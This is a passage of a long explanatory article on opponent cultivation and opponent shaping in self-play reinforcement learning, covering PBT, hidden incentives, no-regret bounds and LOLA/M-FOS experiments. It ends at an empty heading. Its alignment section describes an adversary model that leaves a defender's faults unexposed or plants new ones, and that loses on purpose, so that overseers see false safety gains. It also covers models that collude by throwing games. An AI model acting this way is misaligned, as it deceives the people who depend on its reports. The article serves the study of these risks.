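# Opponent cultivation in large-scale self-play: what AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, Capture the Flag, hide-and-seek and Go systems showed

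## What it means to cultivate an opponent

Opponent cultivation is a way of winning a series of games against an opponent that learns. The cultivating player accepts worse results for a time, plays so that its opponent acquires or keeps a bad habit, and wins later games by exploiting that habit. The question of whether computer programs do this arises in self-play, where a program trains by playing against current or past copies of itself. Self-play produced much of the strength of AlphaZero in Go and chess, AlphaStar in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five in Dota 2.

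Programs trained through self-play often have weaknesses that other programs find. This alone doesn't show cultivation, which requires one program to have caused the weakness in another. If researchers don't report cultivation, they may have looked for it and found none, they may not have looked, or their training procedure may have been unable to reward it.

### How programs learn from their own games

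In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the agent's goal as maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In a game, the only reward may be the final result. In 1992, IBM researchers trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon by trial and error in games against versions of itself. StarCraft is harder because the agent must take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's account of its StarCraft program.

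The agent also needs an opponent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes two basic procedures. The first keeps one fixed opponent and looks at each step for a version of the agent that does better against it. Progress stalls once the agent is far stronger, because winning nearly every game gives it no information about how to improve. The second, self-play, avoids this by making the agent's latest version its next opponent, so the opponent improves as the agent does.

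Most large systems mix the two procedures. Researchers save copies of an agent's parameters during training (checkpoints) and later use them as opponents. A checkpoint whose parameters no longer change is a frozen opponent. It may have many weaknesses, but further play cannot give it new ones. A learning opponent updates its parameters from its games against the agent, so the agent's moves become part of the opponent's training data.

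Some systems also train many agents in parallel and select among them. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (PBT). Each member of the population trains in the ordinary way for a while, and PBT then compares its performance with the others'. A member that lags behind replaces its parameters with those of a stronger one. It also copies the stronger member's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which ordinary training does not change) and alters them slightly at random before training resumes. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) describes a typical setup, which replaces the bottom 20% of the population with copies of the top 20% and multiplies hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2.

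Learning therefore runs on two timescales, with many small parameter updates between occasional rounds of selection. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that PBT can do worse than a good hand-made schedule because its selection is greedy, favouring settings that score best now over those that would lead to better results later. The same selection would work against play that loses games now and makes up for them only after the next round of selection.

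### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Self-play rests on the assumption, made explicit by Balduzzi and colleagues, that if each version beats the one before, the latest version beats them all. This holds in a transitive game, where every agent has a rating and the higher rating wins. It fails in a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock.

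DeepMind uses the same game to explain how training goes wrong. An agent that favours rock loses to a successor that has learned paper. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats its predecessor, but the agents make no overall progress. Researchers call the underlying fault forgetting, because the agent loses the ability to beat opponents it used to beat.

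Now suppose two separate agents go round this cycle. Agent A plays rock, so agent B learns paper. A loses for a while, then learns scissors and wins. A is only responding, slowly, to whatever B is doing at the time. But to someone who saw only the results, A's play would look like bait, because it taught B to rely on paper, and A lost games in the process and then benefited.

Real games contain a great many cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes a game as a top whose height represents skill and whose width at each height represents the number of cycles at that level. The top is widest at middling skill and narrow among the best players. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof relies on two Go players being able to pass each other at least 1,000 bits of information through their choice of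 moves while either can still win. Strategies can therefore identify themselves to each other and then win or lose in any prearranged pattern, including a cycle. No sensible player would use such strategies, so the theorem shows only how much room for cycles there is.

The same paper also gives a more practical warning that a learning algorithm meant to beat a given set of opponents may produce an agent that others can easily exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues cite AlphaStar's exploiters, which were trained to beat particular opponents, and the tricks that human players found against OpenAI Five. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also lists easily exploited policies among the ordinary results of self-play in games where theory doesn't guarantee convergence. An obvious weakness in a self-play agent is therefore weak evidence that another agent put it there.

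One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays against a mixture of all its earlier strategies. An agent that now plays scissors, for example, still practises against the rock it used to play. DeepMind found that even this did not produce strong StarCraft agents.

### Four conditions

An adversary cultivates an opponent when all of the following hold:

1. The opponent is learning, so that games against the adversary change its parameters.
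2. The adversary's play causes the weakness. Had the adversary played otherwise, the opponent would not have acquired the weakness, or would have lost it.
3. The adversary gives something up for it. A better immediate option was open, and the later payoff accounts for the adversary's passing it over.
4. The adversary later collects, winning games by means of that weakness.

An invented game shows what each condition does. Two programs, a kicker and a keeper, play 200 penalty kicks. The kicker shoots left or right and scores whenever the keeper dives the wrong way. The keeper follows a crude learning rule, diving to the side that has received more kicks so far and picking a side at random when the counts are equal. A kicker that chooses sides at random scores 100 goals on average, whatever the keeper does.

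A cultivating kicker first shoots left 100 times. It expects half a goal from the first kick, when the keeper picks a side at random, and none from the other 99. It then shoots right 100 times. Past left kicks still outnumber right ones before each of these shots, so the keeper dives left every time and all 100 go in.

In narrow exploitation, a player uses a weakness it did nothing to create. Suppose an earlier opponent had already sent the keeper 100 kicks to the left. A new kicker tries the right, finds it open and scores at once, without having given up any kicks to set this up. If the keeper's designers had stopped it from learning, the kicker could go on scoring there indefinitely.

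Accidental influence is harder to distinguish from cultivation. A kicker may begin training with a random preference for the left and be slow to lose it. The keeper learns to dive left, the kicker goes a long time without scoring, and when training finally moves the kicker to the right, it scores 100 times in a row. Its record of goals is identical to the cultivator's. If the series had been due to end after 100 kicks, the slow learner would still have shot left, but the cultivator would have had no reason to. The third condition is meant to capture this difference, and it is the hardest of the four to check from published results.

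In ordinary teaching, the kicker does give up goals it could have scored. A coaching program might send soft shots into a neglected corner until the keeper learns to cover it. But the keeper ends up with one fewer weakness, and the coach never uses the change to score more goals later.

Cultivation also includes preserving a weakness the opponent already has. A kicker facing a keeper that already leans left could send some shots left, where the keeper can save them, only to stop the counts of left and right shots from evening out.

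### What the sacrifice can earn

Over the whole series, the cultivating kicker expects 100.5 goals, half a goal more than a kicker choosing at random. Giving up the early goals gains the kicker almost nothing unless some kicks matter more than others. If the first 100 kicks are practice and the last 100 are the match, the cultivating kicker scores 100 goals in the match, compared with an expected 50 for a random kicker.

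*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a more general result with a similar implication. It studies a far-sighted player facing a "no-regret" learner, one that in hindsight could not have done significantly better by playing any single action throughout. Under many no-regret rules, the learner's running payoff totals, one for each action, almost determine what it will do next, so the far-sighted player can steer the learner by influencing those totals. In a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, steering brings no lasting advantage. Over T rounds the player earns at most VT plus an amount that grows more slowly than T, where V is the average payoff per round it could have guaranteed itself without steering. In some games where the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed and the learner has three or more actions, steering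 can permanently raise the player's average payoff against common learning rules.

The crude keeper has no such protection. A kicker that alternates left and right scores on three kicks out of four. The count is level before each left shot, so the keeper guesses and the shot scores half the time. Before each right shot the count leans left, so the keeper dives left and the shot always scores. The kicker is exploiting a fault that was in the learning rule from the start, not cultivating the keeper, because it gives up nothing on the left shots, which score as often as they would under random play.

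Learners that react less sharply lose less. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) analyses a family of learning rules whose step size η sets how strongly the learner responds to past payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who alternates to keep the learner swinging gains a surplus of at least the order of ηT over T rounds, while a player who mixes the three throws evenly gains none. With η near 1/√T, a standard choice, the surplus is of the order of √T. Over 10,000 rounds that is around 100 points, or 0.01 per round, up to a constant factor.

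*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) describes a tradeoff between preserving a learner's habit and profiting from it, because the action that exploits the habit also feeds into the learner's scores and may destroy the habit. The invented keeper behaves this way, since every goal on the right brings its count one kick closer to level. The paper proposes moving only partway towards the most profitable action.

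These theorems concern small games and mostly assume players who know the payoffs and the learner's rule in advance. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that little work exists on the case where the learner's payoffs are unknown. An agent in a self-play system starts out knowing neither the payoffs nor its opponent's learning rule, and that opponent is a neural network without a no-regret guarantee. The theorems show that cultivation is a coherent strategy and give a reason to look for it where some games count for more than others, but they do not establish whether a StarCraft agent could find it.

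### Why alignment researchers ask

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and often propose training one system to find the faults of another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which behaviour people would judge to be good. People would then review the failures and add them to the training data.

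Later, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model together. A defender trained against a fixed set of attacks soon reached near-perfect scores, then did poorly on unfamiliar tests. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept succeeding, but it relied on unfaithful revisions of prompts and did not cover a broader range of attacks. Joint training produced more robust defenders. It is also the arrangement that meets the first condition for cultivation, because the defender learns from the attacker's play.

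All such schemes rely on the adversary to attack the faults it can find. A cultivating adversary would leave some faults alone or train new ones into the defender. Its success rate would fall in the meantime, and the people running the scheme would see what looked like a defender getting safer.

Cultivation could arise in two ways. First, the training procedure may reward it, if it scores the adversary over a stretch of play long enough to include both the sacrifice and the payoff. In this case the adversary needs no plan, and perhaps no representation of the fact that its opponent learns. But its influence on the opponent must improve its score, the procedure must be able to detect the improvement, and the adversary must come to behave that way.

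The other route is through a learned objective that nobody specified. Training selects agents by their behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour throughout training. A kicker whose learned aim is to win the current match and one whose learned aim is to have a beatable keeper next season may play identically for a long time. The second might eventually lose on purpose, even under a procedure that penalises every loss. This route requires far more of the adversary, which must have an aim that extends beyond the current game, some understanding that its opponent is learning, and a usable prediction of what the opponent will learn. Training would also discourage deliberate losses, since each one lowers the reward. The argument for this route is so far mostly theoretical, but it limits what can be learned from examining the training procedure. Showing that a procedure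 could not have rewarded cultivation rules out only the first route.

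## When training would reward influence over an opponent's learning

Whether a training procedure can reward cultivation depends largely on how it credits wins. Suppose an adversary normally wins half its games against a learning opponent. For 100 games it plays in a way that gives the opponent a bad habit, and its win rate falls to 40%, so it wins 10 fewer games than normal. For the next 200 games it exploits the habit, and its win rate rises to 65%, so it wins 30 more games than normal. Over the 300 games, it gains 20 wins.

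Reinforcement learning algorithms for games usually credit a win or loss only to the moves of that game. During the first 100 games, the moves that cultivate a bad habit in the opponent lose more often than ordinary moves would, so training removes them. The extra wins come after game 100, and the algorithm credits them to the moves that exploit the habit, not to the moves that created it. An adversary trained this way would therefore learn to exploit any bad habit it came across, but would lose any tendency to create one.

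Stopping the count early has the same effect. If the procedure scores the adversary after game 100 and then resets the adversary, the score includes the 10 lost wins but none of the later extra wins. If researchers reset the opponent at that point, the habit disappears and the extra wins never happen.

The credit horizon is the stretch of play over which the training procedure can reward an action for its later consequences. Here it must reach past game 166, because the adversary needs 67 games with a win rate 15 percentage points higher to recover the wins it gave up. At game 150, its score would still be 2.5 wins down.

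Discounting shortens the horizon further. Suppose an algorithm did carry credit from one game to the next and gave each later game g times the weight of the one before. With x = g¹⁰⁰, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if x² + x > 2/3, which requires g to be above about 0.992. If each game lasts 1,000 moves, the discount factor per move would have to be above 0.99999.

Selection among many agents can have a longer horizon than the learning inside each agent. Population-based training (PBT), which DeepMind also used in its Capture the Flag system, can compare agents on their total results over many games. If it counted all 300 games, the cultivating agent would usually have more wins than an otherwise identical agent facing its own copy of the opponent. The difference between their win totals has a standard deviation of about 12, so an expected lead of 20 wins would put the cultivating agent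 ahead in roughly 19 comparisons out of 20. A comparison at game 100 would favour the other agent. A comparison that counted only the last 100 games would include the cultivating agent's 15 extra wins but not the wins it gave up earlier.

The outcome also depends on who else plays the opponent. If both agents play the same opponent, the second agent can exploit the bad habit without having given up wins to create it. It gains 30 wins to the cultivator's 20, so selection favours it.

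Finally, a training procedure can reward cultivating play only after it occurs. An agent that tries random moves in single games will rarely repeat the same sacrifice for 100 games. A population member with a quirk might, because its parameters carry the quirk from game to game.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training procedures find such incentives. They studied learning programs that change the data they will later receive, an effect they call auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. A game-playing program causes the same kind of shift when its play changes its opponent's habits.

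Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive. It is present if the behaviour would improve the program's score. It is revealed if the program would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the program actually behaves that way. In the 300-game example, the incentive is present as long as the same opponent keeps learning and playing. Assigning credit game by game hides it. Selection over all 300 games could reveal it, but the agent might still not pursue it because it never happened to try the right moves. When an incentive is hidden, the behaviour can still happen by accident.

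A program's failure to pursue an incentive is therefore poor evidence that training hides it. So Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" simple enough that a program should pursue any incentive that training reveals.

In the supervised test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 increases the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and reduces it by σ² on the next step, where σ² is the variance the first number would otherwise have.

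The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point immediately and raises it by one point on the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent's learning algorithm counted only the current reward. An agent passes by defecting, because cooperation means that training has revealed the incentive to give up current reward for later reward.

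Plain gradient learners passed both tests, almost never acting on the hidden incentives. When Krueger and colleagues added PBT as an outer loop without changing the reward, the agents often failed. The researchers tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and failures became common with large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual agent that does well by investing, and frequent selection gives that agent more chances to spread.

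A longer credit horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because PBT scored each agent only on the last step of an interval, and agents failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection responds to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably receiving the benefit now. In their example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defection, earns 1/2, and gets copied. On the next step, its earlier defection reduces its score to −1/2, the lowest in the population.

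Two control experiments separated these explanations. One replaced PBT with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm that maximised the summed reward over the interval. Non-myopic behaviour appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which is the effect of a longer horizon. The other experiment had no outer loop and trained agents by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with γ at zero. In 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and this still happened in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues had set the first state to "cooperate" and given the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without some such favourable start, the agents always learned to defect.

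The single-step PBT result is the most troublesome for self-play. An agent already facing a weakened opponent will score well in recent games, and selection can copy it on that basis. Selection can therefore reward an investment in an opponent even when agents learn game by game and selection uses only recent games, conditions that researchers might think rule this out. The unit tests make this much easier than a real game would, because the benefit always comes one step later and the agent has only a single number to learn. In StarCraft, an adversary's influence would need to survive many of the opponent's updates.

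### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of an environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its surroundings, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Under PBT this hurts the first learner twice, because it has lost reward and a competitor's score has gone up. The two agents sharing one opponent are in the same situation.

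In the unit tests, the method brought undesired behaviour close to the level of the plain learners, except in a population of 10 with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

The method did not work in a simulation of news recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type of article, and users whose interests the recommender served well came back more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without PBT, and repeated this 20 times. They used only PBT's copying step, applied it every 10 steps, and selected recommenders by accuracy. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the user base shifted sooner. In most runs, a single type of user took over within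 a few hundred steps.

Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because the simulation makes users respond to whatever they see. Above 60% accuracy, however, recommenders trained with PBT caused more shift than equally accurate ones trained without it, which is evidence for a revealed incentive. Below 60%, they caused less. Adding context swapping made little difference to the shift under PBT, and without PBT it mostly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another. Learning opponents diverge in the same way, so rotating adversaries among them may be a weaker safeguard than the unit tests suggest.

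The idea had first appeared in a workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, which identified meta-learning (learning that adjusts another learning process, as PBT does) as the source of the incentive. The closest related field is performative prediction, the study of predictive models that change the population they predict. It distinguishes a stable model, which has the lowest error possible on the data it produces, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error possible when each model's effect on the data is included. An optimal model would therefore influence the population wherever that lowered its error.

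*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends both notions to populations that respond to the model and also drift independently of it. Opponents in self-play usually change in both ways, since they also learn from games against others. Lee and Zrnic ask when methods such as repeated retraining can keep up with these changes. Krueger and colleagues instead ask whether a training procedure will find the incentive to cause them.

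### How much a zero-sum game allows

Even an adversary with an unlimited credit horizon faces a limit if its opponent learns well enough. Let A(x, y) be the adversary's payoff when it plays x and the opponent plays y; the opponent receives −A(x, y). As before, V is the value of the game, the average payoff per round that the adversary can guarantee itself.

Suppose they play T rounds, and let x̄ be the mixed strategy that uses each action as often as the adversary did. If the opponent had played one action y throughout, the adversary would have earned T·A(x̄, y). For at least one y, this is no more than T·V, because no mixture guarantees the adversary more than V. A no-regret opponent falls short of its best single action by at most R, its regret, which grows more slowly than T. The adversary therefore earns at most T·V + R, so its average surplus per round is at most R/T, which shrinks towards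 zero as T grows. Deng and colleagues prove the limit this way. The proof holds for any plan the adversary follows, including every possible sequence of sacrifices and payoffs.

The surplus vanishes only in the long run, and 300 games may not be long enough. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives bounds for a learner that uses multiplicative weights, a rule that plays each action with a probability proportional to e raised to η times the action's total payoff so far, where η is the step size. With m actions, and a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the bounds together imply that the adversary's surplus over T games is at most log(m)/η + ηT/2.

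For two actions and 300 games, the bound is smallest at a step size η of about 0.07, where it is about 10 extra wins. With that step size, the adversary could not have gained 20 extra wins if its normal 50% was the value of the game. With η at 0.5, the bound is about 38 extra wins, so the example's 20 are possible. If η stays fixed as T grows, the bound grows in proportion to T, and the average surplus per game need not shrink to zero. Assos and colleagues prove that many other zero-sum games also allow the surplus of order ηT that alternation earns in rock-paper-scissors.

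They also study a learner that updates continuously, which approximates multiplicative weights with very small steps. Against this learner, the adversary's best plan in a zero-sum game is to play one fixed mixture throughout. Integrating the learner's rule shows why. The adversary's total payoff is

−(1/η) · log[(e^(−ηH₁) + … + e^(−ηHₘ)) / m],

where Hᵢ is what the adversary would have earned if the learner had always played action i. Each Hᵢ depends on how often the adversary used each of its actions but not on their order. An adversary that loses first and collects later earns exactly what it would have earned by shuffling the same moves.

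Against such a learner, cultivation can only trade early wins for later ones. Training rewards this only if later games count for more, as they do when PBT scores agents at the end of an interval.

Outside zero-sum games, preparation can add to the total. The payoffs below are an example from Deng and colleagues, with the far-sighted player's listed first and the learner's second. The learner is "mean-based", meaning it nearly always plays whichever action has the best total so far, and ε is a very small positive number.

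| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player chooses Top for the first half of the series. The learner settles on Left, while the running total for Mid sinks to about −T/2. The player then switches to Bottom. Left's tiny lead soon disappears, and the learner moves to Right, whose total is still zero. Mid would now be the learner's best reply, but its total takes the whole second half to recover. While the learner plays Right, the player collects 2 per round, and it averages about 1 over the series. If it had announced a fixed mixture in advance and let the learner respond, it could have averaged no more than 0. The player gives up almost nothing to cause the mistake it profits from, since Top and Bottom both score 0 against Left.

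Auctions offer a similar opportunity. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) cites a 2018 result that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract the full value of the trade, more than a strategic buyer would concede. A learner can protect itself by meeting a stricter standard called no swap regret, which requires that, for each action it played, no other action would have done much better in the same rounds. Deng and colleagues show that the far-sighted player then gains no lasting advantage, even outside zero-sum games. For games with several learners, *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows how much one player can guarantee itself by repeating a single mixed strategy.

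A good plan may also be hard to compute. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can efficiently come arbitrarily close to the best plan against a learner that always best-responds to the history of play. Their proof concerns short series in which the best plan earns only one point more than the alternative. It leaves open whether a roughly optimal plan is easy to find. An adversary that evolves under selection needs only a profitable plan, not a near-optimal one.

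Go and StarCraft are zero-sum between two players, so the limit would apply to them if the agents were no-regret learners, but deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee that they are. In Go, a single "action" in the sense of the theorems is a complete strategy for the game. If a learner using multiplicative weights had to choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, the bound above would fall below one percentage point of win rate only after about 3.5 million games, even with the best step size. A neural network has one set of parameters rather than a separate total for each strategy. Training adjusts those parameters mostly on the basis of moves the agent actually made, and the network is prone to forgetting. Researchers may also keep the learning rate well above the level the theorems require. An adversary might therefore gain more from such an agent than the theorems allow against a no-regret learner.

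### The meta-game of learning

Researchers noticed in the 1990s that self-play could reward something other than playing well. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network with almost the simplest possible method. They created a challenger by adding random noise to the current champion's 3,980 parameters, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won clearly enough, they moved the champion's parameters 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds the program won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong public program.

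To explain why such a crude method worked, Pollack and Blair described training as a second game played on top of backgammon, the "meta-game of learning". In this game a teacher, the challenger, poses problems that expose the weaknesses of a student, the champion, and the student does best by avoiding correction. The champion can do this by becoming stronger, but also by steering play into a narrow range of positions where challengers find nothing to exploit. In chess, it could also avoid correction by aiming for draws.

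Where draws are impossible, the two sides can take turns throwing games by playing badly early on. This could protect a champion under Pollack and Blair's scoring. They played games in pairs with the order of play reversed, and at first a challenger had to win three games out of four to replace the champion. If whoever moved first always threw the game, each side would win one game in every pair and the champion would never change. The challenger would probably share the habit, since it is a slightly altered copy of the champion. Pollack and Blair call such outcomes "mediocre stable states" and describe them as Nash equilibria of the meta-game, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.

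A mediocre stable state resembles cultivation in that both sides lose games they could have won and keep weaknesses that honest play would have corrected. But neither side later exploits the other's weaknesses. Both benefit from the lack of correction, so "collusion" is the better word. Sklar, Blair and Pollack later applied the same model to human students learning from software tutors, where collusion between student and tutor can also make learning fail.

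Pollack and Blair suggested that backgammon escapes these states because the dice keep creating new positions and a few bad early moves rarely lose the game. They estimated winning chances by replaying positions from the program's own games with different dice rolls. The chances typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other. This supports their account of backgammon, but they did not alter the game to see whether collusion would appear.

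Gerald Tesauro, who created TD-Gammon, disputed the strength of their program. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, he tested his 1992 networks directly against Pubeval, found that they did substantially better than their program, and suggested that the simpler method had learned only a linear approximation to good play. His objection weakens the claim that the dynamics of backgammon explain TD-Gammon's success more than the learning algorithm does. It does not settle whether self-play partners in other games would learn to throw games to each other.

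## Experiments in which one agent does shape another's learning

The field of opponent shaping builds agents to influence how other agents learn, for hostile or cooperative ends. Its experiments show what cultivation looks like when researchers try to produce it, and how much help the cultivating agent needs.

Most of these experiments use tiny games that two agents play repeatedly. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. A player that chooses at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

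Matching pennies is the closer comparison for Go and StarCraft because it is zero-sum. The no-regret bound applies to it, so a shaper can gain in the long run only from faults in how its opponent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can also gain by giving the opponent a reason to cooperate.

### Looking one update ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA and compared it with a "naive learner", which adjusts its parameters to raise its own return as if the opponent would stay the same. A LOLA agent evaluates its parameters against what the opponent will be after its next update.

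Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent and the opponent, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The calculation has three steps:

1. Predict the opponent's next update. A naive opponent with step size η changes its parameters by Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.
2. Estimate the agent's return after that update, which is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.
3. Differentiate this estimate with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed. With the agent's own step size δ, the agent changes its parameters by

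δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂].

The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much a change in the opponent would help the agent with how much the agent's own parameters can cause that change.

A simplified version of matching pennies shows what the second term does. Let x be the agent's lean, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let y be the opponent's. If the agent wins on a match, its average payoff is xy. A naive opponent changes its lean by −ηx, and the LOLA agent changes its own by δ(y − ηx). The first term, y, exploits the opponent by making the agent lean the same way. The second term, −ηx, moves the agent back towards an even mixture, because the further it leans, the further the opponent's next update will move against it.

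So in this zero-sum game, looking one update ahead makes the agent more cautious. That fits what Foerster and colleagues found over 50 training runs of repeated matching pennies. Pairs of LOLA agents almost always ended at an even mixture of heads and tails, while pairs of naive learners never did. In a matching-pennies tournament against other learning algorithms, LOLA finished near the middle.

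It did better in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used, mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Two naive learners ended up defecting and scored −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. The LOLA agent scored higher, but the learner also did better than under mutual defection.

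This version of LOLA needs the opponent's parameters and a correct model of its learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the opponent's behaviour. They tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coloured coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Pairs of LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters collected their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for pairs that used estimates.

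The learning rule is a harder problem, because a LOLA agent treats its opponent as naive even when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as though it could shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, drops the predicted update. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the agent's average in the same situation. The method adds the product of the agent's accumulated past advantages and the other player's current advantage to the agent's own advantage. Training then favours actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has been doing badly. In a two-player zero-sum game, the other player's advantage is the agent's own with the sign reversed, so the extra term only rescales or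 reverses the signal the agent was already learning from.

Advantage Alignment has mainly been used to encourage cooperation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied it to a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. They first made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, which created a real conflict between private and common interest. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than the ordinary learners in the comparison.

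### A hundred updates ahead

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the one-update limit with a method called M-FOS, which treats each episode of the ordinary game as a single move in a larger game. The shaper chooses a policy, the two agents play an episode, the opponent updates its parameters, and the shaper chooses its next policy. After 100 episodes, training adjusts the shaper to increase its total return over all of them, then starts again with a newly initialised opponent.

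A loss in episode 10 that brings a larger gain in episode 60 therefore counts in the shaper's favour. The 300-game example needed this arrangement, which has the added advantage that the shaper can practise on one beginner after another. The shaper needs no model of the opponent's learning rule, but in the small games it does see the opponent's policy parameters after every episode.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. Both scores fall outside the range that ordinary learning produces. M-FOS scored higher than it would have under permanent mutual cooperation, and the learner scored lower than it could have by always defecting.

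Plots of the shaper's policies show that it began by playing tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move, until the opponent had learned to cooperate. It then alternated between outright defection and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to keep the opponent cooperating.

This meets all four conditions for cultivation. The opponent was learning, and it learned to cooperate because of the shaper's play, since two naive learners end up defecting. While both sides cooperated, the shaper earned −1 per round, although defecting would have earned it 0. It benefited later, when it defected against an opponent that was still cooperating.

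In matching pennies, M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against a naive learner, equivalent to winning 60 rounds in 100. LOLA averaged 0.02 against the same kind of opponent. Lu and colleagues describe M-FOS as pulling the learner's policy around in a cycle and staying one step ahead of it.

It is less clear that the shaper sacrificed anything to do this. In the stripped-down game, the opponent's lean goes from y to y − ηx after each round. Squaring that expression and adding up over T rounds gives the shaper's total payoff, provided the lean never reaches either end of its range:

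(y₀² − y_T²)/(2η) + (η/2)(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_T²).

Here y₀ is the opponent's lean at the start and y_T its lean at the end. The first term is what the shaper gains by using up a bias the opponent already had. The second is what it gains from the opponent overshooting with each update, which is at most η/2 per round. If the shaper leads an unbiased opponent into a strong lean and then exploits it until the lean is gone, the shaper's losses and gains cancel, except for the gain from overshooting.

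By this formula, a lasting average of 0.20 requires an η of about 0.4, which lets a single update move the opponent across a fifth of its range. The formula is only a guide, because the learners in the experiment had five parameters each and used a different update. But it suggests that the shaper's winnings in matching pennies came largely from its opponent's large learning steps. The result shows that an agent can control a learner in a zero-sum game, but not whether the third condition, a real sacrifice, was met.

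The advantage disappears when each side can shape the other's learning. Two M-FOS agents averaged 0.0 in matching pennies. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in the game of chicken, where a player gains a point by driving straight at an opponent that swerves, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. They scored so low because each drove straight, expecting the other to learn to swerve. In self-play, an agent that learned to shape would soon meet opponents doing the same.

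### Memory, and an opponent that stops learning

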